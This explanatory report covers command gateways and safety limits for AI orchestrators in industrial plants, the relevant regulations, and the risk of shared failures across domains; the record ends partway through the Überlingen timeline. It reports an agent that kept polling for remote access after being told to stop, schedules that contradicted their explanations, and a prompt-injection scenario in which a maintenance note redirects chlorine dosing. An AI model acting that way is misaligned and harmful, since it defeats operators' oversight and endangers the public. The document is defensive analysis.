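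### One command through a gateway

The table shows how a gateway would handle a hypothetical command. The gateway is like the one in the dry-room plant, but it also checks the plant's current state. The supply-air set point is 17°C, and the agent's command would raise it to 18°C. The permitted range and the 3°C limit on total change come from the real plant, while the other limits are invented.

| Step | What the gateway does | Result |
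|---|---|---|
| 1. Permitted list | Checks that this agent may change this set point | It may |
| 2. Value range | Checks that the new value is between 15 and 21°C | 18°C is within the range |
| 3. Rate of change | Allows 1°C at a time, at least ten minutes apart, and 3°C in total | This is the first change, of 1°C |
| 4. Plant state | Checks that air is flowing, because the electric heaters could overheat in still air | The airflow is normal |
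| 5. Recent human action | Checks that nobody has changed a setting in the past 30 minutes | The last change was yesterday |
| 6. Write | Sends 18°C to the programmable logic controller (PLC) | The PLC accepts it |
| 7. Read back | Reads the set point from the PLC | It is now 18°C |
| 8. Log | Records the request, the checks and the result | The entry is complete |

If any of the first five checks fails, the gateway refuses the command and logs the reason. The check for human action prevents the agent from undoing something an operator has just done for a reason the agent cannot see. For example, an operator might cool the air before inspecting a heater.

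The rate limit matters because the chamber responds slowly. Each extra degree in the supply air eventually warms the chamber by 0.15 to 0.2°C, but it takes three hours to get about two-thirds of the way there. After ten minutes the chamber has warmed by only about 0.01°C. An agent that checked then might conclude that its command had failed and ask for another degree, and then another. The value range would let it continue to 21°C, but the limit on total change stops it at 20°C.

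That limit also meant that the agent could enter the target band but could not achieve the full 0.6°C rise, because raising the supply air temperature by three degrees warms the chamber by only about 0.5°C. Engineers have to choose limits that stop a mistaken agent but still let a competent one do its job.

### The same command in two plant states

Taukoor and colleagues tested whether language models could do the fourth check. They wrote 15 pairs of cases in which the same command was safe in one plant state and unsafe in another. For example, switching on a mixing tank's heater was acceptable at 40°C but not at 92°C. A model earned credit only if it judged both cases in a pair correctly, so a model that always refused scored zero.

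| What made the decision | Correct pairs from the command alone | With the safety rules added | With rules and plant state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Always allow, or always refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A program that applies the rules | — | — | 15 |

Without the plant state, the model had no way to tell the two cases in a pair apart, so the three apparent successes came from random variation between answers. A more capable model could not do reliably better with the same information. With the plant state, leading models would probably outperform these four, which are small by 2026 standards.

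The rule-checking program was certain to get all 15 pairs right because the same rules defined the correct answers. Its score therefore does not show whether the rules would keep a real plant safe. But when engineers can write down a rule, a short program can apply it exactly every time, so there is little reason to ask a second language model to check the first.

Given only the commands, Mistral Small refused all 50 cases and was right in 33, because most of the cases were unsafe. Mistral 7B allowed all 50 and was right in 17. Neither model could distinguish safe cases from unsafe ones, and ordinary accuracy would have hidden this.

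Taukoor and colleagues sent no commands to equipment, and they gave the models clean, current readings. A real gateway may receive an old reading, or the plant may change after the gateway checks a command but before it writes the command to the equipment. Someone could reach into a machine half a second after the gateway approves a higher speed, so the machine's own interlock still has to stop the machine.

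### A coating machine with limits on its server

A gateway can also be part of the equipment's control software. In *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (Penkov, Fu and colleagues, 2026), an agent wrote recipes for a machine that makes X-ray mirrors by depositing thin layers of ruthenium and carbon on glass. Each of the 30 pairs of layers was meant to be 6.85 nanometres thick. Before the first deposition, the researchers decided to accept an average error of up to 3%.

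The agent used 17 software tools in three tiers of authority. The lowest tier allowed reading, the next allowed uploading and running recipes, and the highest allowed direct commands to devices. The agent's access key covered only the lower two. The machine's control software checked every request against the key and applied the same interlocks to the agent as to human operators.

Enforcing these limits in software was safer than writing them into the agent's instructions. At one point the machine was in local mode, which blocks remote commands. The agent had been told to stop in that situation, but it kept checking whether remote mode had returned. The block still prevented it from operating the machine remotely.

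| Mirror | Average thickness of each pair of layers | Error |
|---|---|---|
| First, using the laboratory's calibration figures | 8.25 nm | 20.5% |
| Second, using the same recipe | 8.19 nm | 19.6% |
| Third, after the agent's first correction | 6.70 nm | 2.26% |
| Fourth, after its second correction | 6.80 nm | 0.79% |

The agent's first recipe failed mainly because carbon built up about 30% faster than the laboratory's records indicated. After receiving measurements of the finished mirrors, the agent corrected most of the error in one step. A person relying on the same records might have made the same mistake. The researchers had planned to make another mirror from a person's recipe using the same software, but never did.

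The recipe for the first two mirrors passed every automatic check. In an earlier attempt, the machine ran the whole recipe with an empty holder because the operator had forgotten to load the glass. The control software could confirm that the agent had permission to run the recipe, but it could not detect the missing glass or predict layer thickness. Separate measurements revealed both problems.

Penkov and colleagues also found 16 defects in the software and records around the agent, several of which show why a gateway should read a value back. The control software reported success as soon as it accepted a request, before the machine had acted. It also accepted one form of power-supply command and then silently discarded it, so the agent would have treated the supply as on.

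A lost connection creates a similar problem, because it leaves unclear whether the agent's last command went through. The software linking the agent to the machine therefore retried only requests to read data. Repeating "raise the temperature by 1°C" could raise it by 2°C, although a command such as "set the temperature to 18°C" would be safe to repeat.

The lead researcher owns the company that sells the control software, so he has an interest in showing that it works. The study does report the product's defects. But nobody tried to break through the limits, so the study is weak evidence that they would stop an attacker.

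### Simulating a command before sending it

A gateway that checks only fixed rules may approve a set point the plant cannot reach. If a reactor's cooling valve is stuck, for example, a lower temperature target may be within the permitted range but have no effect. *From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) tested a stronger check that runs each proposal in a simulation first. If the simulated plant does not recover, the language model receives the reason and proposes something else. After a limited number of attempts, a conventional safety program takes over.

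The researchers introduced faults into two simulated plants, a mixing unit and a chemical reactor:

| Model | Successful runs, mixing unit | Successful runs, reactor |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 60 of 60 | 28 of 30 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51 of 60 | 23 of 30 |

A reactor run counted as a failure if it ended with the conventional safety program, even if the plant kept operating. When the reactor's cooling valve stuck nearly closed, GPT-4.1-mini found a workable response in all ten runs and GPT-4o-mini in only four. Even with more feedback, GPT-4o-mini kept proposing changes that failed in the simulation.

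These results may be optimistic, because the plants were themselves simulations. A digital twin of a real plant would be less accurate, and it could test responses only to faults that someone had modelled. The runs also took 33 to 52 seconds on average, fast enough for some slow processes but far too slow for an emergency shutdown. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, by the same team, recommends using rule checks that take little compute when the agent chooses between fixed operating modes, and using simulation when it changes set points.

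Siemens sells the *Industrial Artificial Intelligence Orchestration Layer*, which is mainly a command gateway and which it says combines several of these safeguards. Siemens says the product checks every AI suggestion against the machine's state, interlocks, permissions and plant rules before anything reaches a PLC. It says the product also tests model updates on a simulated plant before deployment and resolves conflicts between AI systems. The dry-room gateway did neither, so these would be useful additions, but Siemens' description includes no test results.

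### Commands that are safe only separately

*ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI advice in industry, assesses safety separately for each proposed action. Even if an AI diagnoses a fault correctly, its proposed repair may exceed its authority or break a procedure. Each action must therefore pass a series of checks, and doing well on one cannot make up for failing another. However, two actions that each pass every check can still cause harm together.

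Researchers had already found this problem in smart homes. *Discovering IoT Physical Channel Vulnerabilities* (2021) describes apps that are safe individually but put residents at risk when their physical effects combine. For example, a heater controlled by one app might warm a room enough that another app opens the windows.

A similar thing could happen in a building where every domain has a good gateway. Suppose an orchestrator controls both the ventilation and the power system in a room with 60 lead-acid battery cells. It can send two commands:

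- The ventilation gateway lets it slow the fan from 400 to 100 cubic metres of air an hour when the room is empty.
- The power gateway lets it start an equalising charge, a deliberate overcharge that evens out the cells. This raises the current from 5 to 100 amps.

Overcharging splits the water in the cells and releases hydrogen, which can burn once it makes up about 4% of the air. The building's limit is 1%. If all the current splits water, 100 amps releases about 2.5 cubic metres of hydrogen an hour. Dividing this by the airflow gives the approximate level at which the hydrogen settles:

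| | Fan at 400 m³ an hour | Fan at 100 m³ an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Charging at 5 amps | 0.03% | 0.13% |
| Charging at 100 amps | 0.6% | 2.5% |

Either command alone keeps the hydrogen below 1%, but together they raise it to 2.5%. Both gateways have applied their rules correctly.

Limiting each orchestrator to one domain would not remove this danger. Separate orchestrators for ventilation and power might both act at night, when the room is empty and electricity is cheap. A single orchestrator could be safer if it understood the connection, though its owner should not rely on that.

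Each gateway could instead read from the other domain. The power gateway would refuse an equalising charge while the fan was slow, and the ventilation gateway would refuse to slow the fan during the charge. This works if the commands arrive one after the other, but if they arrive together, each gateway may check before the other has acted, and both may approve. An airflow switch wired directly to the charger would avoid this problem and still work if both gateways failed.

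Another solution is one gateway that checks commands to every domain together. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) proposes this for data centres, as a design rather than an experiment. Separate agents would propose changes to computing work, power, cooling and optical network routes. A coordination layer would check whether the combined changes met every domain's limits, and a simulation would then test them. A language model would interpret people's requests and explain decisions but would take no part in carrying them out.

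Such a gateway would have to cover many interactions. Two domains form one pair, but ten form 45, and some dangers might arise only when three commands coincide. The gateway would also miss any danger that its rules and simulation left out. Since every command would pass through it, it would be a shared component whose failure could affect every domain.

### One agent over several systems

No published experiment appears to have given one language-model agent authority over several critical domains, such as a building's ventilation, power and doors. In the closest experiments, agents schedule household appliances, where a mistake usually costs money or reduces comfort.

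In *Physically Constrained Agentic AI for Energy Scheduling* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2026), one orchestrator coordinates a simulated home's washing machine, dishwasher, car charger and heat pump. The home can draw at most 12 kilowatts. The charger and the two smaller appliances together use 11.2 kilowatts, which leaves 0.8 for a heat pump that can use up to 12. Schedules that are reasonable for each device alone can therefore exceed the home's limit when combined.

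A conventional program checked every schedule, and none of the first 54 for the whole home passed. The program initially reported only the first violation it found. The researchers then had it identify the conflicting appliances, give limits for all the relevant heat-pump settings and request a complete new schedule. With this feedback, the two largest models produced acceptable schedules in all six runs. Each model produced the same schedule in all three of its runs, so there were only two different schedules.

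The language models' schedules cost 19% and 88% more than the best possible one. A conventional optimisation program found the best schedule in about 0.05 seconds, while the models took 34 and 85 seconds on average. For a problem that engineers can express in equations, the models were therefore more useful for understanding the resident's request than for calculating the schedule.

An earlier experiment suggests that coordinating devices is harder than controlling them one at a time. In *Agentic AI Home Energy Management System* (2025), an orchestrator had to schedule a washing machine, a dishwasher and a car charger. *LLMs for Agentic Home Energy Management* (Jonah, Moses and colleagues, 2026) reports that two of the models in that experiment scheduled single appliances perfectly but failed to coordinate all three. Another model matched the best possible schedule, so the difficulty depends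 partly on the model. But an orchestrator that passes a separate test in each domain may still fail when managing them together.

Jonah and colleagues ran their own larger test, with five models and more than 1,100 runs. Over a simulated week, the agents achieved 97% to 98% of the extra savings that perfect scheduling would offer over a simple off-peak timer. But some models explained a deadline correctly and then committed a schedule that missed it. A person who approved the schedules by reading the explanations could have missed those errors. The researchers recommend that an independent program check every schedule before it reaches an appliance.

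## Rules that apply across sectors

In the experiments, researchers set the limits on each agent. The owner of a working plant also has to consider rules and guidance written for many industries. Some cover network security and others cover AI, and most are voluntary.

### The December 2025 guidance

The guidance that CISA and eight other agencies published on 3 December 2025 is the closest thing to a shared international position on AI in operational technology. The agencies warn against letting language models make safety decisions because of concerns about reliability, so a more reliable model would weaken the case for the warning.

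The agencies also warn that tighter coupling can cause cascading failures, a danger that better models would not necessarily remove. If a pumping station cuts its flow and the power staff hear about it by telephone, someone has a few minutes to object, but an orchestrator could change both the water and power systems within a second.

Besides limiting active control by AI without a person in the loop, the agencies suggest extra safeguards if an AI changes the control logic itself, namely safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or points where a person has to step in. They also prefer to send data out of the OT network, and recommend one-way transfers if it goes to business networks. Even collecting data can cause trouble, so in the agencies' invented example of a maintenance tool for a generator, data collection may use no more than 80% of the network's bandwidth. The supply vessel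 that drifted when testers flooded its network shows why such a cap is useful.

CISA wants owners to be able to bypass or replace the AI and return each process to conventional automation or manual control. Owners should decide in advance how poor the AI's performance may become before they switch, and add AI failures to their emergency plans. The agencies also warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills they need for manual operation.

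Falling back is harder when one orchestrator runs many processes. Suppose it sets the pressure at 40 pumping stations, and an operator needs 15 minutes to put one station under manual control. Two operators would need five hours for all 40. Local controllers could return to stored set points in seconds, but engineers would first have to check that those set points are safe when all stations use them together.

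Some of the guidance concerns contracts. Owners should ask whether the AI can run on site without a constant connection to the supplier, and should keep the ability to switch off AI features. Suppliers should tell customers if they find signs that the AI could give bad advice or act wrongly. The NSA (2025), whose AI security centre helped write the guidance, says in its announcement that owners should use AI in OT only when clear benefits outweigh the risks.

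All of this is voluntary. The document creates no legal duties, and a company that ignores it breaks no rule by doing so.

### Zones and conduits in IEC 62443

IEC 62443 is a series of security standards for industrial control systems. It is voluntary unless a contract or a regulator requires it. Part 3-2, published in 2020, describes how to divide a plant into zones, which are groups of equipment with the same security needs. The connections between zones are called conduits.

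The owner first estimates the worst damage an attack could do, then groups the equipment into zones and gives each zone a target security level. Level 1 covers accidental misuse, and level 4 covers well-resourced attackers with specialist knowledge. A firewall on each conduit typically blocks any traffic that the owner has not expressly allowed.

Business systems and control systems must be in different zones, and safety equipment must be in separate zones from ordinary controls. The separation may be physical or logical, and logical separation can use firewall rules on shared network hardware. If the owner cannot separate safety equipment from ordinary controls, the whole zone counts as safety-related. Under this approach, the workstation that the Triton attackers used would belong in the safety zone, because it could reprogram the safety controllers.

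An orchestrator can undo much of this separation without breaking through a firewall. Suppose a water company has separate zones for pumping, chlorine dosing and site power, with no direct traffic between them. It installs an orchestrator in a fourth zone and gives it an account in each of the other three. An attacker breaks into the pumping zone and hides an instruction in a maintenance note. The orchestrator reads the note and sends the dosing zone a much higher chlorine set point. The dosing zone's firewall checks the sender, the account and the type of message, and lets the command through because all three are valid.

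A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Assume that attackers have a 2% chance of breaking into each zone in a year, and that break-ins are independent. Before the company installs the orchestrator, the chance of an attack reaching the dosing zone is 2%. Afterwards, if a break-in anywhere is enough to misdirect the orchestrator, the chance is:

1 − 0.98⁴ ≈ 7.8% a year

The chance that attackers reach pumping, dosing and power in a single year rises from 8 in a million to the same 7.8%. These figures are an upper bound, because some attempts to mislead the orchestrator would fail. If only one in ten break-ins to the pumping or power zone misled the orchestrator, the risk to the dosing zone would still be about 4.3%, because attackers could also break into the orchestrator's own zone.

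The orchestrator's zone therefore needs at least the security level of the most sensitive zone it can command. Even that may not stop prompt injection. The way the company stores the orchestrator's credentials also affects what an intruder could do:

| Arrangement | What someone who takes over one orchestrator can do |
|---|---|
| One account that works in every zone | Send any command the account allows, in every zone |
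| A different account for each zone, all stored with the orchestrator | The same, although staff can cancel one account without disturbing the others |
| A command gateway in each zone, which holds that zone's account | Send only the commands and values that each gateway allows, possibly in harmful combinations |
| A separate orchestrator and account for each zone | Send commands in one zone, unless the orchestrators pass instructions to one another |

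Separate passwords are therefore a weak defence if the orchestrator can use all of them. The third arrangement lets one orchestrator coordinate the zones while engineers limit what it can do in each. The fourth comes closest to a domain limit, although one faulty update could still affect every orchestrator.

Part 3-3 of IEC 62443 lists technical controls for each security level. At level 4, a control system must be able to require two approvals for an action that could seriously affect the process. An owner should not let the orchestrator give either approval, because the person giving the other may be relying on the orchestrator's description of the plant.

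### The EU AI Act's critical infrastructure category

Unlike the guidance and IEC 62443, the EU's AI Act is law, though its main duties for critical infrastructure do not apply yet. Its high-risk category includes AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity.

The provider of such a system must manage its risks, control the quality of its training data, document the system and make it keep logs. The provider must also design the system to be suitably accurate, robust and secure against cyberattacks, and to let people oversee it and stop it safely. The safe way to stop may differ between the domains an orchestrator controls, since cutting the fuel protects a refinery heater but stopping the engine may endanger a ship.

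For critical infrastructure, the provider checks its own compliance without an outside assessor and registers the system with a national authority. The organisation using the system must assign competent people to oversee it, and must suspend it if they have reason to think it has become dangerous.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties because technical standards and national enforcement bodies were late. For critical infrastructure, they now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI safety components in regulated products, such as lifts, they apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

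A system already in use before the relevant date is exempt from the duties until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. An orchestrator that a private company installs in November 2027 could therefore run for years without having to comply. If its supplier replaced the underlying model every few months, authorities would have to decide whether a new model counts as a significant design change.

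The amended Act also redefines "safety component", and the new definition may determine whether the Act covers orchestrators at all. It excludes AI used solely for purposes such as optimisation, automation or convenience, with no bearing on safety, but includes AI whose failure would endanger health and safety, whatever its purpose. An orchestrator that sets water pressure to save energy could therefore be a safety component if the wrong pressure could injure someone.

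The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) appeared in May, two months before the amendment, and are narrower. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), the draft covers AI that directly protects the infrastructure from physical harm, or that supervises another system that does. It excludes AI that only improves performance, efficiency or cost. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

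The draft adds another condition, which is that a government must have designated the organisation using the AI as a critical entity. The same software could then be high-risk at one water company and exempt at another. Applied to earlier examples, the category would probably work as follows:

| Orchestrator | In the critical infrastructure category? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sets pressure for a designated water company | Probably, if a mistake could endanger people | Water supply is on the list |
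| Trades electricity from 200,000 home batteries | Unclear | Electricity supply is on the list, but the company may have no designation and trading protects nothing |
| Runs hospital ventilation | No | Hospitals are not on the list |
| Optimises a refinery heater | No | Oil refining is not on the list |
| Coordinates a ship's engine and pumps | No | Road traffic is the only transport on the list |

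Some of the excluded systems may still be high-risk through product law, which covers products such as pressure equipment and medical devices. For aircraft and ships' equipment, the AI Act's requirements come mainly through those industries' own rules.

In one of the draft's examples, a maintenance tool for gas pipelines falls outside the category if the existing safety systems keep working independently. In another, a tool that forecasts demand to optimise a power grid falls outside it if other systems handle the core safety functions. An owner who keeps safety systems separate from the AI may therefore have fewer duties, much as a power plant can avoid a higher rating under CIP-002 by dividing its controls. But an AI that runs equipment closer to its limits can make an independent safety system act more often, and the exemption could fail to account for this extra risk.

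Human approval does not take a system out of the high-risk category because, the European Commission reasons, it does not change what the system is for. A supplier that markets its product for almost any use also cannot avoid the category by forbidding high-risk uses in its terms of service. If its marketing promotes those uses, the Commission would treat the product as intended for them.

The draft also partly defines what counts as one AI. It treats several AI systems as a single system if they work together towards a high-risk purpose, including agents that coordinate through linked actions. A water company could not avoid the rules by splitting its orchestrator into a pumping agent and a dosing agent. Because the test depends on a common purpose, thirty orchestrators that shared only a password would probably still count as separate systems.

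### The bright-line proposal

Equipment suppliers have proposed a simpler rule, based on the type of AI and the importance of what it controls. *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), a briefing published by the International Society of Automation (ISA), sets out this rule in what it calls bright-line criteria. The briefing draws on research by Tim Roxey, a former security chief at NERC, and on a working group that included staff from ABB, Honeywell, Rockwell Automation and Schneider Electric. It is not an official ISA position.

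The main criterion is that generative AI, which includes language models, should never act alone in the most critical systems. A person, whom the briefing calls the command broker, must decide on each action. Other forms of machine learning have much more freedom:

| Importance of the controlled system | Examples | Generative AI | Other machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | Nuclear safety systems; high-impact grid systems | Guides a person, who decides | May act alone |
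| Middle | Other nuclear systems important to safety; medium-impact grid systems | Informs a person, who decides | May act alone |
| Lowest | The rest of a nuclear plant; low-impact grid systems | May take limited actions alone | May act alone |

The briefing sets the limit for generative AI below the highest tier, but its table also requires a person to decide in the middle tier. The actual limit is therefore one tier lower than the proposal's headline suggests.

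Rules would be better based on whether engineers can verify an AI system than on whether it is deterministic. The working group would treat machine learning and language models differently because, it argues, machine learning can be deterministic and engineers can test it, whereas a language model may answer the same question differently each time. But engineers can remove most of a language model's randomness without making its decisions correct, and an image-recognition network may give identical answers every time and still be hard to certify, as in aviation. A rule based on verification would also restrict some of the machine-learning products that suppliers already sell.

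In one of the briefing's own scenarios, an operator sets the maximum load for a car-charging station on the advice of an AI assistant that relies on a machine-learning forecast. The forecast is wrong, the chargers draw too much power, and the local power line overloads and disconnects. The bright line would not have prevented the overload, because the forecast used an older kind of machine learning and a person made the decision.

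The scenario's proposed remedy is to connect the charging software to the grid's control system so that the software can check live measurements. A domain limit could forbid that connection if it covered reading data as well as issuing commands.

The briefing also describes an older method that resembles a command gateway. Industrial controllers can contain too much code for engineers to prove that they will do only what they should. Some engineers put the practical limit for such a proof at about 20,000 lines. For certain systems where a failure could be extremely serious, engineers surrounded the complex controller with a simpler logic device that they could test completely. The controller could use all its features as long as it stayed within the simpler device's limits.

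The proposal's tiers depend on the importance of each controlled system, so it could miss the combined effect of many small ones. This gap is smaller on the grid, where the tiers follow CIP-002, whose ratings can account for combined capacity. Many other industries have no comparable rating, and some have no regulator to create one.

### ISO and IEC work on AI and functional safety

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly, such as a shutdown system closing a valve. The main international document on AI in this field is ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in January 2024. It is a technical report, so it offers information but sets no requirements.

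The report classifies each use of AI by how it relates to a safety function. The AI may carry out or support the function directly, or engineers may use it only while developing the function. It may also be outside the function but affect it indirectly, or be separated well enough to have no effect on it.

An orchestrator that saves energy in the refinery heater would indirectly affect the shutdown system if it made dangerous drops in flow more common. A gateway that kept the flow well above the minimum might move the orchestrator into the separated group. The same orchestrator could belong to different groups for different safety functions, so an owner who connected it to ten domains would need to repeat the analysis for every function it might affect.

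The report also sorts AI technology into three groups by how well engineers can verify it. Existing safety standards are sufficient for the first group, the second needs additional methods, and no known set of methods is adequate for the third. Engineers would find it hard to argue that a large language model belongs in the first group.

ISO and IEC have been preparing a more demanding document, TS 22440, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. All three parts were still drafts in 2025. In December of that year, CISA said that international AI standards were mostly suited to office and business computing, and that AI systems might not meet the safety standards that industrial plants require.

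### What each rule limits

| Rule | Whom it binds | What it separates or limits | Does it count domains? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance from CISA and eight other agencies | Nobody; it advises infrastructure owners | Safety decisions by language models, active control without a person, and permanent routes into OT networks | No |
| IEC 62443 | Companies that adopt it or have to follow it under a contract or regulation | Business systems from control systems, and safety equipment from ordinary controls | No, but each added zone needs a conduit and a risk assessment |
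| EU AI Act | Providers and users of high-risk AI in the EU, from December 2027 for critical infrastructure | The design, oversight and use of AI safety components | No; it considers the system's purpose and the danger if it fails |
| Bright-line criteria in *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* | Nobody; it is a proposal | Generative AI acting alone in important systems | No; it considers the importance of each controlled system |
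| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Nobody; it is a technical report | The influence of AI on safety functions | No; it considers one safety function at a time |

None of these five texts sets a domain limit, and neither do IEC 61511, the Autonomous Ships Code or CIP-002. Other countries' laws, insurance policies or individual contracts may contain one.

A company could therefore comply with all eight texts and still let one orchestrator control twenty domains. Several of the texts would make each extra domain more expensive, because the company would have to assess another conduit, another set of safety functions or a larger combined capacity. The cost would depend on how thorough these assessments were, and under the voluntary texts the company could skip them.

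## Arguments for and against limiting the number of domains

None of the rules for plants, aircraft, ships, grids and hospitals contains a domain limit. This is only weak evidence against having one, because most of the rules were written when no single program could sensibly run several of the systems they cover. The purposes behind the rules are a better guide, since a domain limit is worth having only if it serves at least one of those purposes.

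### What each industry keeps apart

Engineers in these industries separate systems to keep protection working when control fails, to stop one program from disturbing another, or to stop one loss from growing into a larger one.

| What the rules keep apart | Examples | How an orchestrator could undo it | Would a limit of one domain prevent that? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control from protection | Refinery shutdown systems, fire alarms, the safety controls on a ship's engine | It runs a heater and can also bypass the heater's shutdown | Only if inspectors count the protection as a separate domain |
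| Program from program | The Boeing 787's shared computers | It sends valid but wrong commands to several programs | Yes, but the limit could also prohibit ordinary flight management |
| One loss from a larger one | Grid reserves, a diving vessel's two thruster groups, hospital power branches | It makes many devices fail at the same moment | No, if all the devices do the same job |

The number of domains is a poor guide to the danger in most of these cases. A limit of two would still let one orchestrator control a heater and its shutdown system, the worst combination in a refinery. It would also let one orchestrator control the 200,000 home batteries that could upset Europe's grid, because they are a single domain.

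Limiting the number of domains works better where the danger comes from one orchestrator controlling many systems. An orchestrator that wrongly concludes an aircraft has landed can do more harm with each additional program it controls. The office tower's frozen people-counter was similar because the orchestrator controlled the doors and power as well as the ventilation.

### Four domains with one shared cause

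Suppose a site has four domains, and each has a 0.01 chance of failing in any year. If they are independent, the chance that all four fail in the same year is:

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00000001, or once in 100 million years

Now suppose the beta factor is 0.1, so one failure in ten has a cause that makes all four domains fail. Each domain still fails with probability 0.01, but 0.001 of that comes from the shared cause. The chance that all four fail together is therefore about 0.001, or once in 1,000 years, which is 100,000 times as high as it would be if the failures were independent.

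The expected number of failures is 4 × 0.01 = 0.04 a year in both cases. The shared cause only changes how the failures are grouped:

| Domains that fail in a year | Independent | Beta factor of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.06% | 96.35% |
| One | 3.88% | 3.50% |
| Two | 0.059% | 0.048% |
| Three | 0.0004% | 0.0003% |
| All four | 0.000001% | 0.1% |

The site with the shared cause has slightly fewer years with a failure, about one in 27 compared with one in 25 at the other site. A good record could hide the added risk, as on the vessel with a shared backup supply.

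Whether the grouping matters depends on what a joint failure costs. Let L be the loss when one domain fails alone, M the loss when all four fail together, and q the yearly chance of a joint failure. If we ignore the rare years in which separate failures overlap, sharing adds this much to the expected yearly loss:

q × (M − 4L)

If a joint failure causes exactly four times the loss of a single failure, sharing an orchestrator adds nothing to the expected loss. If it causes 40 times the loss, sharing adds 0.001 × 36L = 0.036L, which nearly doubles the original expected loss of 0.04L. For some owners, the loss from a joint failure, M, is less than 4L. A shop that has to close for the day loses the same sales whether one system fails or four, so it would lose less if all its failures happened at once.

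A domain limit is therefore worthwhile only if a joint failure does more harm than the same failures would do separately, and by enough to outweigh the limit's drawbacks. An orchestrator that sees all four domains might prevent some failures. If it prevented half of the separate ones, the expected loss would be 0.018L from the remaining separate failures plus 0.001M from joint failures. The total would exceed the original 0.04L only if M were more than 22L.

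The calculation also assumes that the orchestrator adds no failures of its own. If the 0.001 were added to the existing 0.01 for each domain, the expected number of failures would rise to 0.044 a year, and sharing would be harmful even for the shop.

### Why joint failures cost more

A shortage of repair crews is one reason M can be much larger than 4L. Suppose a site has one crew, which needs six hours to restore a domain. Four failures in different months cause 24 hours of lost service in total. If all four domains fail at once, the crew restores them after 6, 12, 18 and 24 hours, so the total is 60 hours.

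Backup supplies can make the difference larger. If each domain has a backup that lasts eight hours, a single failure causes no loss of service. In a joint failure, the last three domains to be restored go without service for 4, 10 and 16 hours, a total of 30 hours.

Speed is another reason for a limit. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems with both complex interaction and tight coupling. Complex interaction means that parts affect each other in ways nobody expects, and tight coupling means that each step follows quickly from the last, with little time to stop and think. An orchestrator can tightly couple two utilities without any change to their pumps or generators.

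Perrow also argued that complex systems need people close to the fault who are free to improvise, while tightly coupled systems need fast, central decisions. He thought an organisation could not do both well. An orchestrator makes the fast, central decisions, but it may leave local staff with less knowledge and authority when something unexpected happens. Limiting each orchestrator to one domain would preserve some of the slack between domains.

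Critics reply that Perrow offered no reliable way to measure complexity or coupling, which makes his theory hard to test. Researchers who studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control found organisations that ran complex, fast-moving operations for years with few serious accidents. Even if Perrow was right, his theory sets no maximum number of domains. In *The Next Catastrophe* (2007), he recommended shrinking the largest concentrations of hazardous material, people and economic power, which is closer to a consequence limit than to a domain limit.

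Theft of operational data is a third reason for a domain limit. Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, describes how attackers inside industrial networks identify engineering workstations and copy configuration files and alarm data to learn how a process works. One group spent months mapping control loops across US infrastructure. Lee runs Dragos, which sells security monitoring for such networks, so he has a commercial interest in the warning.

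An orchestrator needs a map of every connected domain and permission to send commands, and someone who took over its account could obtain both. If each domain had its own orchestrator and the owner stored the credentials separately, the attacker would have to take over each account in turn.

Perhaps the best argument for a domain limit is that engineers can misjudge M, as they did before Britain's 2019 power cut and the 737 MAX crashes. A consequence limit based on a mistaken estimate may permit a disaster, whereas a limit on the number of domains does not depend on that estimate.

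### What a count gets wrong

Any particular limit on the number of domains would be arbitrary. Someone proposing a limit of three would have to explain why a fourth domain is dangerous, and the answer depends on which three the orchestrator already controls. People can also disagree about what counts as one domain. Dallas Fort Worth airport's five building management systems, for example, could be counted as one domain or five.

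If a domain is defined as equipment with its own control system, an owner could comply with a limit on domains by replacing separate ventilation and power controllers with one combined controller. The orchestrator would then command one domain instead of two, but a single controller failure could disable both ventilation and power. Regulators could forbid such combinations, but the limit would then depend on a rule requiring separation.

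A limit also leaves gaps between controllers. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that many accidents happen without any component failing. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. The probable cause was that the landing legs shook as they unfolded, the sensors registered the movement, and the software treated the signal as a landing and shut down the engines while the lander was still about 40 metres up. The legs, sensors and software had each done what their specifications required.

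Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. Engineers should work out which commands would be unsafe in which circumstances, then give each controller the information it needs to avoid them. Problems are especially likely where two controllers have authority over the same thing, or where each assumes that the other is handling it. Separate orchestrators for the battery room's fan and charger would have this problem. Splitting one orchestrator into four would create six pairs of controllers whose responsibilities might overlap or leave a gap.

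### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo jet were flying at about 36,000 feet towards the same point near Überlingen, in southern Germany. The crews could get instructions for avoiding each other from both an air traffic controller in Zurich and TCAS, a device aboard each aircraft that detects nearby traffic and coordinates with the other aircraft's device so that one crew climbs and the other descends.

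The timeline comes mainly from BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official German account. The time of the controller's instruction comes from Swissinfo's *Crash report blames controller and Russian pilots*.

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns the Boeing's crew of nearby traffic |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev's crew to descend |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Boeing's crew to descend and the Tupolev's crew to climb |
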